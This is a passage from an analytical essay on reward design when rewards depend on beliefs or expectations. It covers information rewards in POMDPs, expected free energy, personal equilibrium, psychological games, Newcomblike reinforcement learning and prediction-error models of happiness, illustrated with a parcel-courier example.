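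Their experiments show the drawback of this. In one task, an agent moves on a 3 × 3 grid, sees the colour of its cell and earns more the less it knows about its column. After ten minutes, the solver with guaranteed limits still had a gap of 13.7 between its upper and lower bounds. A solver that did not generalise between beliefs had a smaller gap, 9.2. A version that guessed a limit and doubled it whenever it detected a failure finished in 4 seconds with a gap of 0.1, but its bounds are not guaranteed.

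Tree search avoids the problem by not generalising between beliefs. It simulates possible futures from the current belief and concentrates on the actions that look best. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) adapts tree search to belief rewards of any shape. One of its algorithms computes exact beliefs and requires only a bounded reward. The other estimates beliefs from samples, and the proof that it converges also requires a continuous reward, so the proof does not cover the museum threshold.

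A standard search follows one sampled state at a time. This works for ordinary rewards because they are linear in the belief, so averaging the state rewards gives the right value. It fails when the reward depends on how certain the agent is, because a belief estimated from one sample looks completely certain. In the parcel example, that belief would earn a full bit when the true reward is 0. Thomas and colleagues therefore carry a small bag of samples through each simulation. With too few samples, the search overrates branches that reward knowledge and underrates branches that reward ignorance.

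On a version of the grid task in which the agent should not know its column, their sampling algorithm scored −3.0, against −4.6 for a planner that looked one step ahead and −4.0 for one that looked three steps ahead. It took 70 seconds per 40-action episode, compared with 0.4 seconds for the three-step planner. In another task, the agent could switch between earning rewards for knowing its position and earning larger ones for being lost. The sampling algorithm scored 61.8 with one setting of its exploration constant, but with another it scored 31.2, the same as one-step planning. The method can be used with any reward, but good results can depend on tuning.

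### Continuous spaces

Even calculating the reward is hard when a robot's position can be any point on a plane. Common entropy estimates compare every sample with every other, so doubling the number of samples quadruples the work. Many planners fix the number of samples for each belief and never add more. In *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) instead add a sample each time the search returns to a belief. They store intermediate sums, so the work of adding a sample grows only in proportion to the number of samples. They prove that every belief in the search tree keeps gaining samples, but leave open whether the plan converges to the best one.

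The new planner was tested on two tasks in which a robot finds its position from beacons that give better readings at close range. Both tasks use the same formula to reward information. In the first, the robot has to stop in a goal region, and the information reward only guides the search. With 0.2 seconds of planning per step, the new planner scored 25.9, against 17.5 for a related planner without the information reward. In the second, reducing uncertainty is the objective, with penalties for movement and collisions. The new planner scored 29.0 with 0.1 seconds per step, below a competing planner's 36.7, but with one second per step it scored 45.9, against 38.7 for the competing planner.

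### Expected free energy

Most applications combine a reward for information with ordinary rewards and penalties, so someone has to decide how much weight the information gets relative to the rest. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023), for example, multiplies the information reward by a weight $\lambda$. Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference supplies this weight, so designers need not choose it.

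Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. Agents choose actions that minimise "expected free energy". Wei (2024) explains in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the common form of this quantity has two parts. One measures how well the expected observations match a distribution of preferred observations. The other is the expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy about the hidden state. Both are usually measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the tracking page provides 0.205 nats.

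Cooper and Velasquez begin with "observe-then-commit" problems. The hidden state never changes, and the agent pays for as many tests as it likes before it makes one final decision. Test $k$ costs $c_k$ and has an expected information gain of $I_k(b)$, and final decision $i$ earns $R_i(s)$. Their recursion is

$$V(\text{test } k, b) = -c_k + w\,I_k(b) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid k,b)\, \max_a V(a, b^{k,o}),$$

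$$V(\text{decision } i, b) = \sum_s b(s) R_i(s),$$

with $w = 1$. They prove that, without discounting and over a finite horizon, minimising expected free energy gives the same policy as solving this ρ-POMDP. An extension covers problems in which the agent also moves around, provided that neither moving nor testing changes the hidden state. A CT scan qualifies, but a biopsy does not, because it removes tissue.

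Their experiments compared the agent with weight 1 to a reward-only planner with the same search depth. On a diagnosis task with four conditions and two tests, the agent was right 97.1% of the time and received a reward of −1.50, while the planner was right 89.2% of the time and received −2.37. On Tiger, a classic problem with a single test, the two performed similarly.

In Tileworld, a target is hidden in one of the 64 cells of an 8 × 8 grid. Each scan gives a reward of −1 and reports with 80% accuracy which half of the grid contains the target. A correct guess gives a reward of 10 and a wrong one −50. With a search depth of 2, the agent with weight 1 found the target in 66.5% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for the reward-only planner. With a weight of 100, the agent found it in 98.0%, but the extra scans lowered the total reward.

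In RockSample, the agent moves around a grid, checks rocks from a distance and collects those it thinks are good. The agents here also inspected the components of a structure for faults. The average rewards were:

| Task | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, 3 rocks | 14.00 | 15.67 | 15.67 |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 4 rocks | 14.39 | 15.47 | 13.47 |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 |
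| RockSample, 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.66 |
| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 |

### Does the weight need no tuning?

A weight of 1 is a reasonable default on these tasks, but the evidence does not show that it is the right weight. In the inspection task, no bonus was best with 8 components, and a weight of 5 was best with 16. Cooper and Velasquez's own table of reward-maximising weights gives 0.5 for three of five environments (diagnosis, Tileworld and a simple two-state task) and 1 for the other two. They say that any weight between 0.5 and 2 earns nearly the same reward. But when they generated 100 two-state problems at random, a weight of 1 came close to the best reward in only 9% of them with one step of planning and 32% with three.

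The comparison with tuned weights is also less favourable than it looks, because the weights were tuned to maximise the success rate, whereas a designer who cared about reward would have tuned for reward. With the resulting weights of 20 to 100, the tuned agents tested too much and so earned less reward than the agents they were compared with.

Cooper and Velasquez also offer a theoretical explanation, deriving the weight above which an agent with two states and one remaining test runs the test instead of deciding at once. When errors are very costly, this threshold is negative, which they take as a sign that weight 1 is nearly optimal. However, a negative threshold means the agent would run the test without any bonus, and a lower limit on the weight cannot rule out too much testing. Some of the thresholds they list also do not follow from their formula, which gives about −3.1 for the simple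 two-state task, not the 0.60 they list.

The deeper problem is that the right weight depends on the unit of reward. Suppose that a test costs 0.15, provides 0.205 nats of information and cannot change the agent's decision. With weight 1, the agent runs it. If the designer multiplies all rewards and costs by 10, the test costs 1.5 and the agent skips it, although rescaling an ordinary reward never changes the best policy. If Cooper and Velasquez had stated their rewards in cents instead of whole units, the best weights in their table would have been 50 and 100. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) says that the objective has no separate weight, "but the scale of the preference acts as one". The derivation fixes the weight only after somebody has decided how much reward a nat is worth.

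Performance also depends on discounting and on the task. On the diagnosis task, rewarding the agent for what it knows raised the success rate over reward-only planning by 7.8 percentage points without discounting and by 1.0 with a discount factor of 0.95, but lowered it by 1.6 at 0.9. In a navigation task where moving already brings information, an agent that headed for the most likely goal earned more reward at every grid size than one rewarded for what it knows.

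### Knowledge as a goal and as an aid to planning

According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), maximising expected reward "does not naturally accommodate" information seeking. Wei points out that the best POMDP policy already seeks information whenever it leads to more reward. This is because a policy can react to observations, whereas a plan fixes all actions in advance. The tracking page is worth 0.9 to a user who can react to the notice, but nothing to someone who must decide beforehand. Wei shows that standard active inference evaluates actions as if the agent would not update its beliefs later, and that the information bonus partly makes up for this. The bonus is a rough substitute for the value of the information, since 0.205 nats has no fixed relation to a value of 0.9.

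Cooper and Velasquez's planner does anticipate its later beliefs, but only a few steps ahead, which matters in Tileworld. Before any scan, the best guess is right with probability 1/64. Each scan carries a penalty of 1. One scan improves the expected result of guessing by 0.56, two improve it by 1.46, and four improve it by 5.21. A reward-only planner that looks two scans ahead therefore guesses at once, while one that looks four ahead would start scanning without any bonus. With a correct model and unlimited look-ahead, no bonus can raise the expected reward, because the reward-only planner already maximises it. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that a recursive form of active inference also maximises reward over finite horizons, but only in the limit where preferences for reward become infinitely sharp and outweigh information.

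A bonus for information gain can also distract an agent from its task. Wei proves that adding information gain makes the reward concave in the belief, so the convexity theorem does not apply. The entropy reward rewards the agent for being certain, whereas information gain rewards it for becoming certain and is highest when it knows little. In an observe-then-commit problem without discounting, the gains add up to the initial entropy minus the entropy left at the final decision. An agent that gives information gain a weight of 1 therefore maximises its task reward minus its remaining entropy, and it will give up task reward to run tests that cannot improve its decision.

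If information is only an aid, the designer can cancel this effect with reward shaping. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how researchers extended shaping to POMDPs and corrected the term left over at the end of an episode. The correction would add the remaining entropy back at the final decision, so that every policy collects the same total bonus. The bonus can still guide a search that stops before the end of the task. It could not help a planner that simulates every branch through to a decision, because the bonus would cancel on each branch.

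One way to tell the two uses apart is to ask whether the designer would keep the bonus for an agent that could plan perfectly. In Tileworld, the designer would drop it. Cooper and Velasquez suggest higher weights for safety-critical applications, where accuracy matters more than limiting tests, but a designer could instead raise the penalty for a wrong answer, since that penalty is what makes accuracy important. In surveillance, the designer may well keep the bonus. Araya-López and colleagues defend such cases by arguing that the designer has separated looking for information from using it. The information may still be a means for the people who receive the agent's reports, but the agent's model contains no later decision in which it could be useful. The designer then has to base the weight on knowledge on how much those people would give up to know more.

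## When expectations depend on the plan

State augmentation handles expectations that follow a fixed rule, such as moving halfway towards each outcome. Some users instead work out what to expect from the agent's policy. Suppose that the parcel user knows the courier's habits well enough to expect delivery with exactly the probability $p$ that the courier's policy produces. A delivery then feels like $10 + (10 - 10p)$ and a missing parcel like $-3 \times 10p$, so average satisfaction is

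$$p\,(20 - 10p) - (1-p)\,30p = 20p^2 - 10p.$$

This is 0 if the courier never delivers, −1.25 if the courier delivers a quarter of the time, and 10 if the courier always delivers. The user likes reliable service best but would rather have no service than occasional service.

No reward for outcomes can express that ordering. If a delivery earns $r_1$ and an empty day earns $r_0$, the expected reward is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0$. This is linear in $p$, so its value at 0.25 lies between its values at 0 and 1, but the user's satisfaction at 0.25 is below both. The user's preferences violate the independence axiom, because mixing "no delivery" with a better outcome gives something worse than "no delivery" alone.

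Adding the history to the state does not help, because the same delivery is worth 10 to a user whose courier always delivers and 17.5 to one whose courier delivers a quarter of the time.

The trouble arises because raising $p$ has two opposing effects on satisfaction. If the user expected delivery with probability $q$ whatever the courier did, average satisfaction would be $20p - 30q + 20pq$, which always rises with $p$. When expectations are correct, raising $p$ also raises $q$, which lowers satisfaction. Economists who study such preferences usually look for an equilibrium, meaning a plan and an expectation that fit each other, instead of maximising a reward.

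### Personal equilibrium

The same circularity also arises when people form expectations about their own choices. In an example from Columbia University lecture slides, what a person expects to earn depends on whether they will take a job offer, but whether they take it depends on what they expect to earn. In Kőszegi and Rabin's solution, which the slides also describe, an option is a personal equilibrium if the person would choose it when it is their reference point.

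Slides from Duke University (2024) state the definition for a person who does not yet know which options will be available. The person will face the set of options $D_l$ with probability $Q(l)$ and plans to choose $F_l$ from it. Together these plans produce an overall distribution of outcomes, $G$, which becomes the reference point. The plan is a personal equilibrium if, for every $l$ and every alternative $F'_l$ in $D_l$,

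$$U(F_l \mid G) \ge U(F'_l \mid G).$$

$G$ is the same on both sides. A last-minute change of mind alters what happens, but it cannot alter what the person had expected.

Now suppose the user decides whether to order the parcel, delivery is certain, and ordering costs 30. The user feels this cost directly, without comparing it with any reference point.

| | Orders | Does not order |
|---|---|---|
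| Expected to order | 10 − 30 = −20 | 0 − 3 × 10 = −30 |
| Expected not to order | 10 + 10 − 30 = −10 | 0 |

A user does best to follow whichever plan they expect to follow, so ordering and not ordering are both personal equilibria. Ordering is worth −20 and not ordering is worth 0, so a user who expects to order would be better off expecting not to.

More generally, a user who expects to order with probability $q$ will pay up to $20 + 20q$, which rises from 20 to 40 as they become surer of ordering. Kőszegi and Rabin find the same "attachment effect" in a model of a person shopping for shoes. If the shopper thought prices were more likely to be low enough to buy, they will pay more when the price turns out to be high. Kőszegi and Rabin also find an opposing "comparison effect", in which a shopper who expected a low price feels a high one as a loss, which makes them less willing to buy.

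The parcel example leaves out the comparison effect. If the user also felt gains and losses in money, someone who expected to pay 30 would feel keeping that money as a gain. Not ordering would then be worth −30 + 30 = 0, so ordering would no longer be an equilibrium. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, which treats money this way, a person who faces no uncertainty and picks the best personal equilibrium behaves exactly as if only consumption utility mattered.

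### Choosing between equilibria and keeping to a plan

When there are several personal equilibria, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people settle on the one with the highest expected utility, which they call the "preferred personal equilibrium". The parcel user would then plan not to order. This assumes that people can choose any expectations they would follow through on. A user who has been looking forward to the parcel for a week may no longer be able to do this.

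Sometimes the best plan is not an equilibrium. If ordering costs 15, a user who plans not to order and keeps to the plan gets 0. But once they expect not to order, ordering as a treat is worth 10 + 10 − 15 = 5, so they order. A user who foresees this will expect to order, and ordering is then worth only 10 − 15 = −5. Expecting to order and then ordering is the only equilibrium, so the user would give up as much as 5 to have someone block the order.

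Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, find a similar problem in saving. In their model, people feel a gain or loss whenever their beliefs about present or future consumption change, but news about future consumption is weighted by a factor $\gamma$, which may be less than 1. Suppose someone has planned to spend the same amount today and tomorrow. With the parcel's weights, a little extra spending today counts twice, once as consumption and once as a pleasant surprise. Taking the same amount from tomorrow counts $1 + 3\gamma$ times, once as lost consumption and $3\gamma$ times as bad news. If $\gamma$ is below one third, the person overspends today, even though the equal split was the best plan to commit to.

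Uncertainty can make this worse. For some values of $\gamma$, a person who would keep to the plan if they knew their wealth in advance will overspend if they are unsure enough about it, however much they turn out to have. Kőszegi and Rabin explain that a definite plan works as a commitment device, because any cut in tomorrow's spending is a clear loss. Someone who was prepared for several possible amounts feels the cut less. A plan must therefore be credible to count in the model. In each period, it must be the best plan given the expectations it creates, and the person may count only on future behaviour that will meet the same condition.

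Researchers can solve such models even for long horizons. *Reference-dependent asset pricing with a stochastic consumption-dividend ratio* (De Gennaro Aquino, He and colleagues, 2024) models an investor who lives forever and compares each period's consumption with what they had optimally planned to consume. With plausible parameters, the model reproduces the historical gap between returns on shares and on safe assets, which the standard model fails to explain. However, safe interest rates vary more in the model than in reality. Market prices are also only indirect evidence about what investors feel.

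A model can also avoid this circularity by not tying the reference point to expectations. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) defines the reference point as the outcome that maximises a formula weighing gains against penalised losses. This definition needs no equilibrium condition, but the reference point may differ from what the person expects, so the model would not capture the parcel user's complaint about unreliable service.

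### Psychological games

So far, a person's plan has determined their own expectations. In a psychological game, a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as moves, and those beliefs may be someone else's. The economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced this framework in 1989.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, begin with a traveller who feels guilty about letting taxi drivers down. The traveller has $M$ in their wallet and chooses a tip $t$. If the driver expects a tip of $\tau$, the traveller's utility is

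$$(M - t) - \theta \max(\tau - t,\, 0),$$

where $\theta$ measures sensitivity to guilt. With 20 in the wallet, an expected tip of 5 and $\theta = 2$, giving 5 is worth 15 and giving nothing is worth 20 − 10 = 10. Whenever $\theta$ is above 1, the traveller gives exactly what they think the driver expects.

The driver takes no action, but the driver's expectation determines the tip. If the driver also predicts the traveller correctly, every tip from nothing to all the money in the traveller's wallet is an equilibrium. The theory then implies that tips match expectations, but does not determine how large they are.

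Reciprocity causes more trouble. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a game between two players, here called Alice and Bob. Alice can stay or reach. If she reaches, Bob can take or give.

| | Alice receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays | 5 | 5 |
| Alice reaches and Bob takes | 1 | 9 |
| Alice reaches and Bob gives | 9 | 1 |

The kindness of a choice is the amount the chooser believes the other person will get, minus the midpoint between the least and the most the chooser could have given them. If Alice thinks Bob will take with probability $p$, she believes that reaching gives him $1 + 8p$ on average, whereas staying gives him 5, so the kindness of reaching is $4p - 2$. The kindness of taking is −4, and the kindness of giving is 4. Each player's utility is their own money plus $\theta$ times the product of the two kindnesses, so players gain by answering kindness with kindness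 and unkindness with unkindness.

With $\theta = 1$, Bob's options after Alice reaches are worth

$$\text{take: } 9 - 4(4p-2) = 17 - 16p, \qquad \text{give: } 1 + 4(4p-2) = 16p - 7.$$

Bob prefers to give if $p$ is above 0.75. If Alice expected him to take, reaching was generous and he wants to reward her. If she expected him to give, reaching was greedy and he wants to punish her.

The usual method for such games, backward induction, finds the best choice at the last move and then works back to the beginning. It fails here because Bob's best last move depends on what Alice believed before he made it. In ordinary games of this type, backward induction also guarantees an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, but this game has none. Whether Bob plans to take or to give, he would rather do the other if Alice knows his plan. The only plan he would still follow when Alice predicts it correctly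 is to take with probability 0.75, which makes both options worth 5 to him.

The formula for kindness can also go wrong. If Alice can offer Bob either 5 or 1, and he will accept either offer, then offering 1 has a kindness of 1 − 3 = −2. If Alice also has a bomb that would leave each of them with −100, the lowest payoff she can give Bob falls to −100, and the kindness of offering 1 jumps to 48.5. Game theorists avoid this by leaving options that hurt everyone out of the calculation, though they disagree about exactly which ones. A designer who wrote the simple formula into a reward function would face the same problem.

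Unlike in an ordinary game, what people will learn after the last move can affect their choices. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, people have different tastes in bright clothing, measured from 0 to 2, and want others to think that their taste is 1, the fashionable level. If tastes stay private, everyone may wear the fashionable colour, because anyone who does not will seem to have an extreme taste. If everyone's taste will later be revealed, dressing fashionably hides nothing, so people wear what they like.

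### When no equilibrium exists

Bob has a randomised plan that he would still follow if Alice predicted it, but some preferences allow no such plan. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of a man who wants to propose marriage only if it will be a surprise. His utility is 1 if he proposes and she is not certain that he will, or if he does not propose and she is certain that he will. Otherwise it is 0. If he plans to propose for sure and she knows his plan, he would rather not propose. If she knows that his plan leaves any chance of not proposing, she cannot be certain that he will, so proposing is strictly better for him than leaving it to chance.

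There is no equilibrium because utility jumps between 99% confidence and certainty. If utility instead fell smoothly as her confidence rose, he could propose with probability one half and she could expect that. Bjorndahl and colleagues defend the jump because people often think in a few coarse categories, such as "unlikely" and "certain", instead of exact probabilities. They think the equilibrium concept may be at fault, because it requires everyone to know everyone's plan, which isn't the case when people want to surprise each other.

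They therefore turn to rationalizability, which requires only that each player's choice be best given some beliefs that are compatible with everyone being rational. They prove that a rationalizable choice exists whenever each player's utility depends on a finite list of statements about moves and beliefs. Rationalizability gives a weaker prediction than equilibrium does. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players resent being expected to defect, there is no equilibrium, but both cooperating and defecting are rationalizable.

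### Solving psychological games by computer

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (*Expectation vs. Reality*, 2024) added psychological games to PRISM-games, a program that checks the behaviour of systems with several decision-makers. The extended program searches for a psychological equilibrium, in which every player's beliefs match what the others actually do and no player can gain by changing strategy while the beliefs stay fixed.

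In equilibrium, beliefs equal the true probabilities of the moves, so the program can replace every belief in the utility functions by the corresponding probability. It then works through all "supports", the sets of moves that each player might use with positive probability. For each support it solves an optimisation problem with these conditions:

- all the moves a player uses are equally good for that player;
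- no unused move is better;
- each player's probabilities add up to 1.

It selects the solution with the highest total utility. Two players have 9 supports if each has two moves, and more than a million if each has ten.

The optimisation problems are also harder than in ordinary games. In one example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a player who does not care what happens chooses between two moves, and the other player's utility is $-\tfrac{400}{81}p^2 + \tfrac{40}{9}p$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This utility is highest at $p = 0.45$, so the program has to search the values between 0 and 1, whereas in an ordinary game it could just compare the two moves. The parcel user's utility, $20p^2 - 10p$, curves the other way and is highest at an endpoint.

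In a game about confidence, a player's payoff can depend heavily on which equilibrium the players reach. Someone submits a proposal, which goes at random to a strict reviewer who always rejects or to a sympathetic one who accepts if the proposer seems confident enough. If the proposer puts the chance of acceptance at $c$, acceptance is worth $1 + 2c$ to them and rejection $-8c$. In the three equilibria, the sympathetic reviewer accepts always, never or a third of the time. The proposer does worst, with −1, when the sympathetic reviewer always accepts, because the proposer is then hopeful but still rejected half the time. When the sympathetic reviewer never accepts, the proposer expects rejection and gets 0. The three people's total utility is 1 in both cases, so the program's criterion ranks them equally.

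For games with several stages, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use backward induction, but the beliefs that affect utility at each stage must be about the moves at that stage. This excludes the sequential reciprocity game, so they turn it into a game with simultaneous moves, which causes problems. For example, when both players have a sensitivity of 1, the program finds an equilibrium in which Alice stays and Bob plans to give. Each player gets a utility of 13, with 5 from money and 8 from mutual kindness, even though Bob's plan doesn't affect anyone's money once Alice stays.

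Their traffic examples are more practical. A pedestrian decides whether to cross in front of a car that has right of way, and the driver decides whether to slow down. The pedestrian's fear of a jaywalking penalty grows with the probability of crossing, multiplied by a constant $\mu$. In one equilibrium, the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps the same speed. When $\mu$ is 2, there is also a dangerous equilibrium in which the pedestrian crosses half the time and the driver slows down three quarters of the time. According to the utility formulas, no equilibrium includes crossing once $\mu$ exceeds 4.

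A longer version repeats the crossing and lets both sides keep an imperfect count of what the other has done. With ten rounds, the game has 506 states and took about a minute to solve. The more attentive both sides are, the less often the pedestrian crosses on average. These averages come from equilibria that the program picked at random at each state, because finding all the equilibria was impractical.

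In another example, a cyclist faces cars that may be driverless. The new model has equilibria in which the cyclist gives way when about 82% of cars are driverless, whereas in an earlier model the cyclist rode on if the share was any higher. This result is hard to interpret because the new model multiplies the cyclist's utilities by the expected share of each type of car and then averages over the types, so it counts each share twice.

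A designer can use the program to find out what would happen if everyone predicted everyone else correctly. The program does not model how people form or revise those predictions, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues leave to future work.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

A courier that learns from experience may end up in an equilibrium without looking for one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study "Newcomblike decision processes", in which the rewards and transitions of an MDP may also depend on the agent's policy. Their main example is a driverless car. On any given day, careful driving reduces accidents and adds little time to the journey. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut the cars off, and the journeys get longer.

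The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the large sum is 10, the small one is 5, and the predictor knows the agent's probabilities. If the agent takes one box with probability $x$, then taking one box earns $10x$ on average and taking both earns $10x + 5$. Taking both is therefore better for any fixed $x$, but the policy earns $5 + 5x$ on average, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

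Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. This works in an MDP because the best policy takes the best action in every state. That isn't true in Newcomb's problem, where, under the best policy, the action the agent takes earns 10 and the other action would earn 15.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows the policy. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate and that the agent eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the algorithm ends up with a reward of 5, when taking one box would have given it 10. If the agent stops exploring, its estimates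 for actions it no longer takes may stay wrong, and it could then keep taking one box by luck.

When a reward depends on the policy only because somebody correctly expects that policy, a ratifiable policy is the learning agent's version of a personal equilibrium. Suppose the courier's reward is the user's satisfaction minus 15 for each delivery. A delivery earns $5 - 10p$ and an empty day earns $-30p$, so delivering earns more at every $p$. The courier learns to deliver every day and earns −5 a day. If it never delivered and the user knew this, it would earn 0. These numbers are the same as those for the user who could not resist ordering at a cost of 15.

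Some algorithms never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but that policy may have to choose actions at random. In "Death in Damascus", the agent must choose one of two cities and avoid the one that Death, who knows its policy, has chosen. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores, cannot settle on this policy.

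Softmax agents more often choose the actions that look better, and they gradually become less random. In simulations of a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, they reliably found the right mixture if their randomness decreased slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which softmax agents almost surely never settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a loss counts ten times as much as a win, the simulated agents kept switching between the moves, though Bell and colleagues have not proved that the switching never stops.

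These examples are deliberately extreme. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy, and in some of those, ordinary learning will find a good policy. The parcel courier, for example, will learn a good policy if deliveries cost nothing, because always delivering is then both ratifiable and best.

### Optimising over whole policies

One can reply that the designer doesn't need an equilibrium and can instead work out what people will expect under each policy, compute the average result and choose the policy with the highest average. For the parcel courier with a delivery cost of 15, that means maximising $20p^2 - 25p$, so the best policy is never to deliver. Bell and colleagues point out that a best policy always exists in the continuous case.

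The reply is right about a single agent whose policy the designer can fix. Each policy still has a single number for the designer to maximise, although that number is no longer an expected reward for outcomes. The designer can recover an ordinary reward by making the choice of $p$ an action at the start and recording it in the state, provided the courier cannot depart from that choice later. Otherwise the courier could announce that it will never deliver, deliver every day and collect a satisfaction of 20 each time from a trusting user, which would make the task one of strategic communication.

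Without step-by-step evaluation, finding the best policy takes much more computation. Dynamic programming can improve a policy one state at a time because the best action in one state does not depend on what the agent would have done in another. That is no longer true when expectations depend on the whole policy, so the designer may have to compare whole policies. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million deterministic policies. If the best policy may randomise and the designer tries 11 probabilities in each state, there are more than $10^{20}$ policies to compare.

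Gradual improvement avoids trying every policy, but it has to include the effect on expectations. For the parcel courier, the slope of $20p^2 - 25p$ splits into two parts:

$$40p - 25 = \underbrace{(5 + 20p)}_{\text{more deliveries}} + \underbrace{(20p - 30)}_{\text{higher expectations}}.$$

An algorithm that compares actions uses only the part of the slope that comes from making more deliveries, which is always positive. Using the full slope is better but may not be enough. A courier that starts with $p$ above 0.625 will still climb towards daily delivery and −5, because the path to 0 first leads downhill. The designer also has to know how expectations respond, or wait after each change until users are used to it.

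Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that searches over a list of policies, each with different probabilities for the actions, and chooses the one with the best guaranteed result over a set of hypotheses about the world. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with a large sum of 10, a small sum of 1 and a predictor that is sometimes wrong. Whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the agent took one box, which is the best policy in those cases.

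However, the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Its success therefore comes from comparing policies instead of actions, not from its caution about unknown worlds. The implementation also handles only problems without states, where the list of policies is short. Bell and colleagues mention that a model could instead be trained to predict the value of any policy from a description of it, but they say it remains to be seen whether this is practical.

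An environment can depend on more than an agent's action probabilities. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances. Such an environment can represent the user who resents a courier for being willing to throw the parcel over the fence. A search over whole policies can account for such dispositions, because a policy specifies what the agent would do even in situations that never arise.

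The search helps only with choices the designer controls. It cannot make the user who plans not to order at a cost of 15 keep to that plan, because the user will choose again when the time comes. It also cannot determine what a taxi driver and a guilty traveller will expect of each other. A designer whose agent deals with such people still has to predict which equilibrium, if any, they will reach before evaluating any of the agent's policies.

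## Rewarding outcomes that beat the agent's expectations

A courier that learns from experience has its own expectations, which are its value estimates. Drawing on psychology, several researchers have proposed that an agent's reward should depend on how results compare with these estimates.

A reward for beating expectations might help an agent learn, describe what makes people happy, or be worth maximising. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, an agent might learn quickly from a reward that resembles no human feeling, and a feeling that people do have might make a poor goal.

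### Prediction error

Let $\hat V(s)$ be the agent's estimate of the value of state $s$. The prediction error at step $t$ is the reward received plus the discounted value now expected, minus the value expected before:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

Suppose that a courier loads a parcel at the depot and then delivers it from the van. Loading earns nothing, delivery earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true values are 9 at the depot and 10 at the van, but the courier's estimates are 4 and 6. The two prediction errors are

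$$\text{loading: } 0 + 0.9 \times 6 - 4 = 1.4, \qquad \text{delivery: } 10 + 0 - 6 = 4.$$

The first error is positive even though loading earns nothing, because the van turns out to be a better place than the courier expected. Learning algorithms use such errors to correct the estimates. Once the estimates reach 9 and 10, both errors are 0. The proposal is to also treat the error as a reward.

### Prediction errors and human happiness

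In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, and to rate their happiness after every two or three choices. The participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end. Their ratings depended on recent guaranteed rewards, the expected values of recent gambles, and the differences between the gambles' results and those expected values. An event five trials back had only 8% of the effect of the latest one.

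Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2. But in a version of the task that hid half of the results, choosing a promising gamble raised happiness even when people never learned how it turned out. With the weights from the original experiment, choosing a gamble between £0 and £2 adds 0.35 to happiness, and the result then adds or subtracts 0.8. Low expectations therefore make people happier with the result but less happy while they wait for it.

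The same pattern appeared among 18,420 users of a smartphone game. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed it in a preregistered 2021 replication, according to FORRT's entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in an online atlas of replications.

The smartphone data are weaker evidence for prediction errors than the number of users suggests. Daswani and Leike (2015) compared three models on these data in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56 for a model based on prediction errors alone, 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' model and 0.59 for a model based on rewards alone. They call the comparison inconclusive because the average reward in the game was close to 0, which makes rewards and prediction errors hard to tell apart.

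A later experiment suggests that the relevant error is not always about reward. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. The prizes were random and visible in advance, so the only thing to learn was which car won more often. Happiness followed surprise about winning or losing more closely than surprise about the amount won. When the better car stayed the same, surprise about winning or losing explained 50% of the variation in happiness, while surprise about the amount explained 38%. However, a model that used only recent wins and losses, without expectations, explained happiness about as well as the best model with expectations.

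These experiments measured how people felt after their choices. They did not test whether people make choices in order to be pleasantly surprised, which we would need to know to model their reward function.

### A definition of happiness for learning agents

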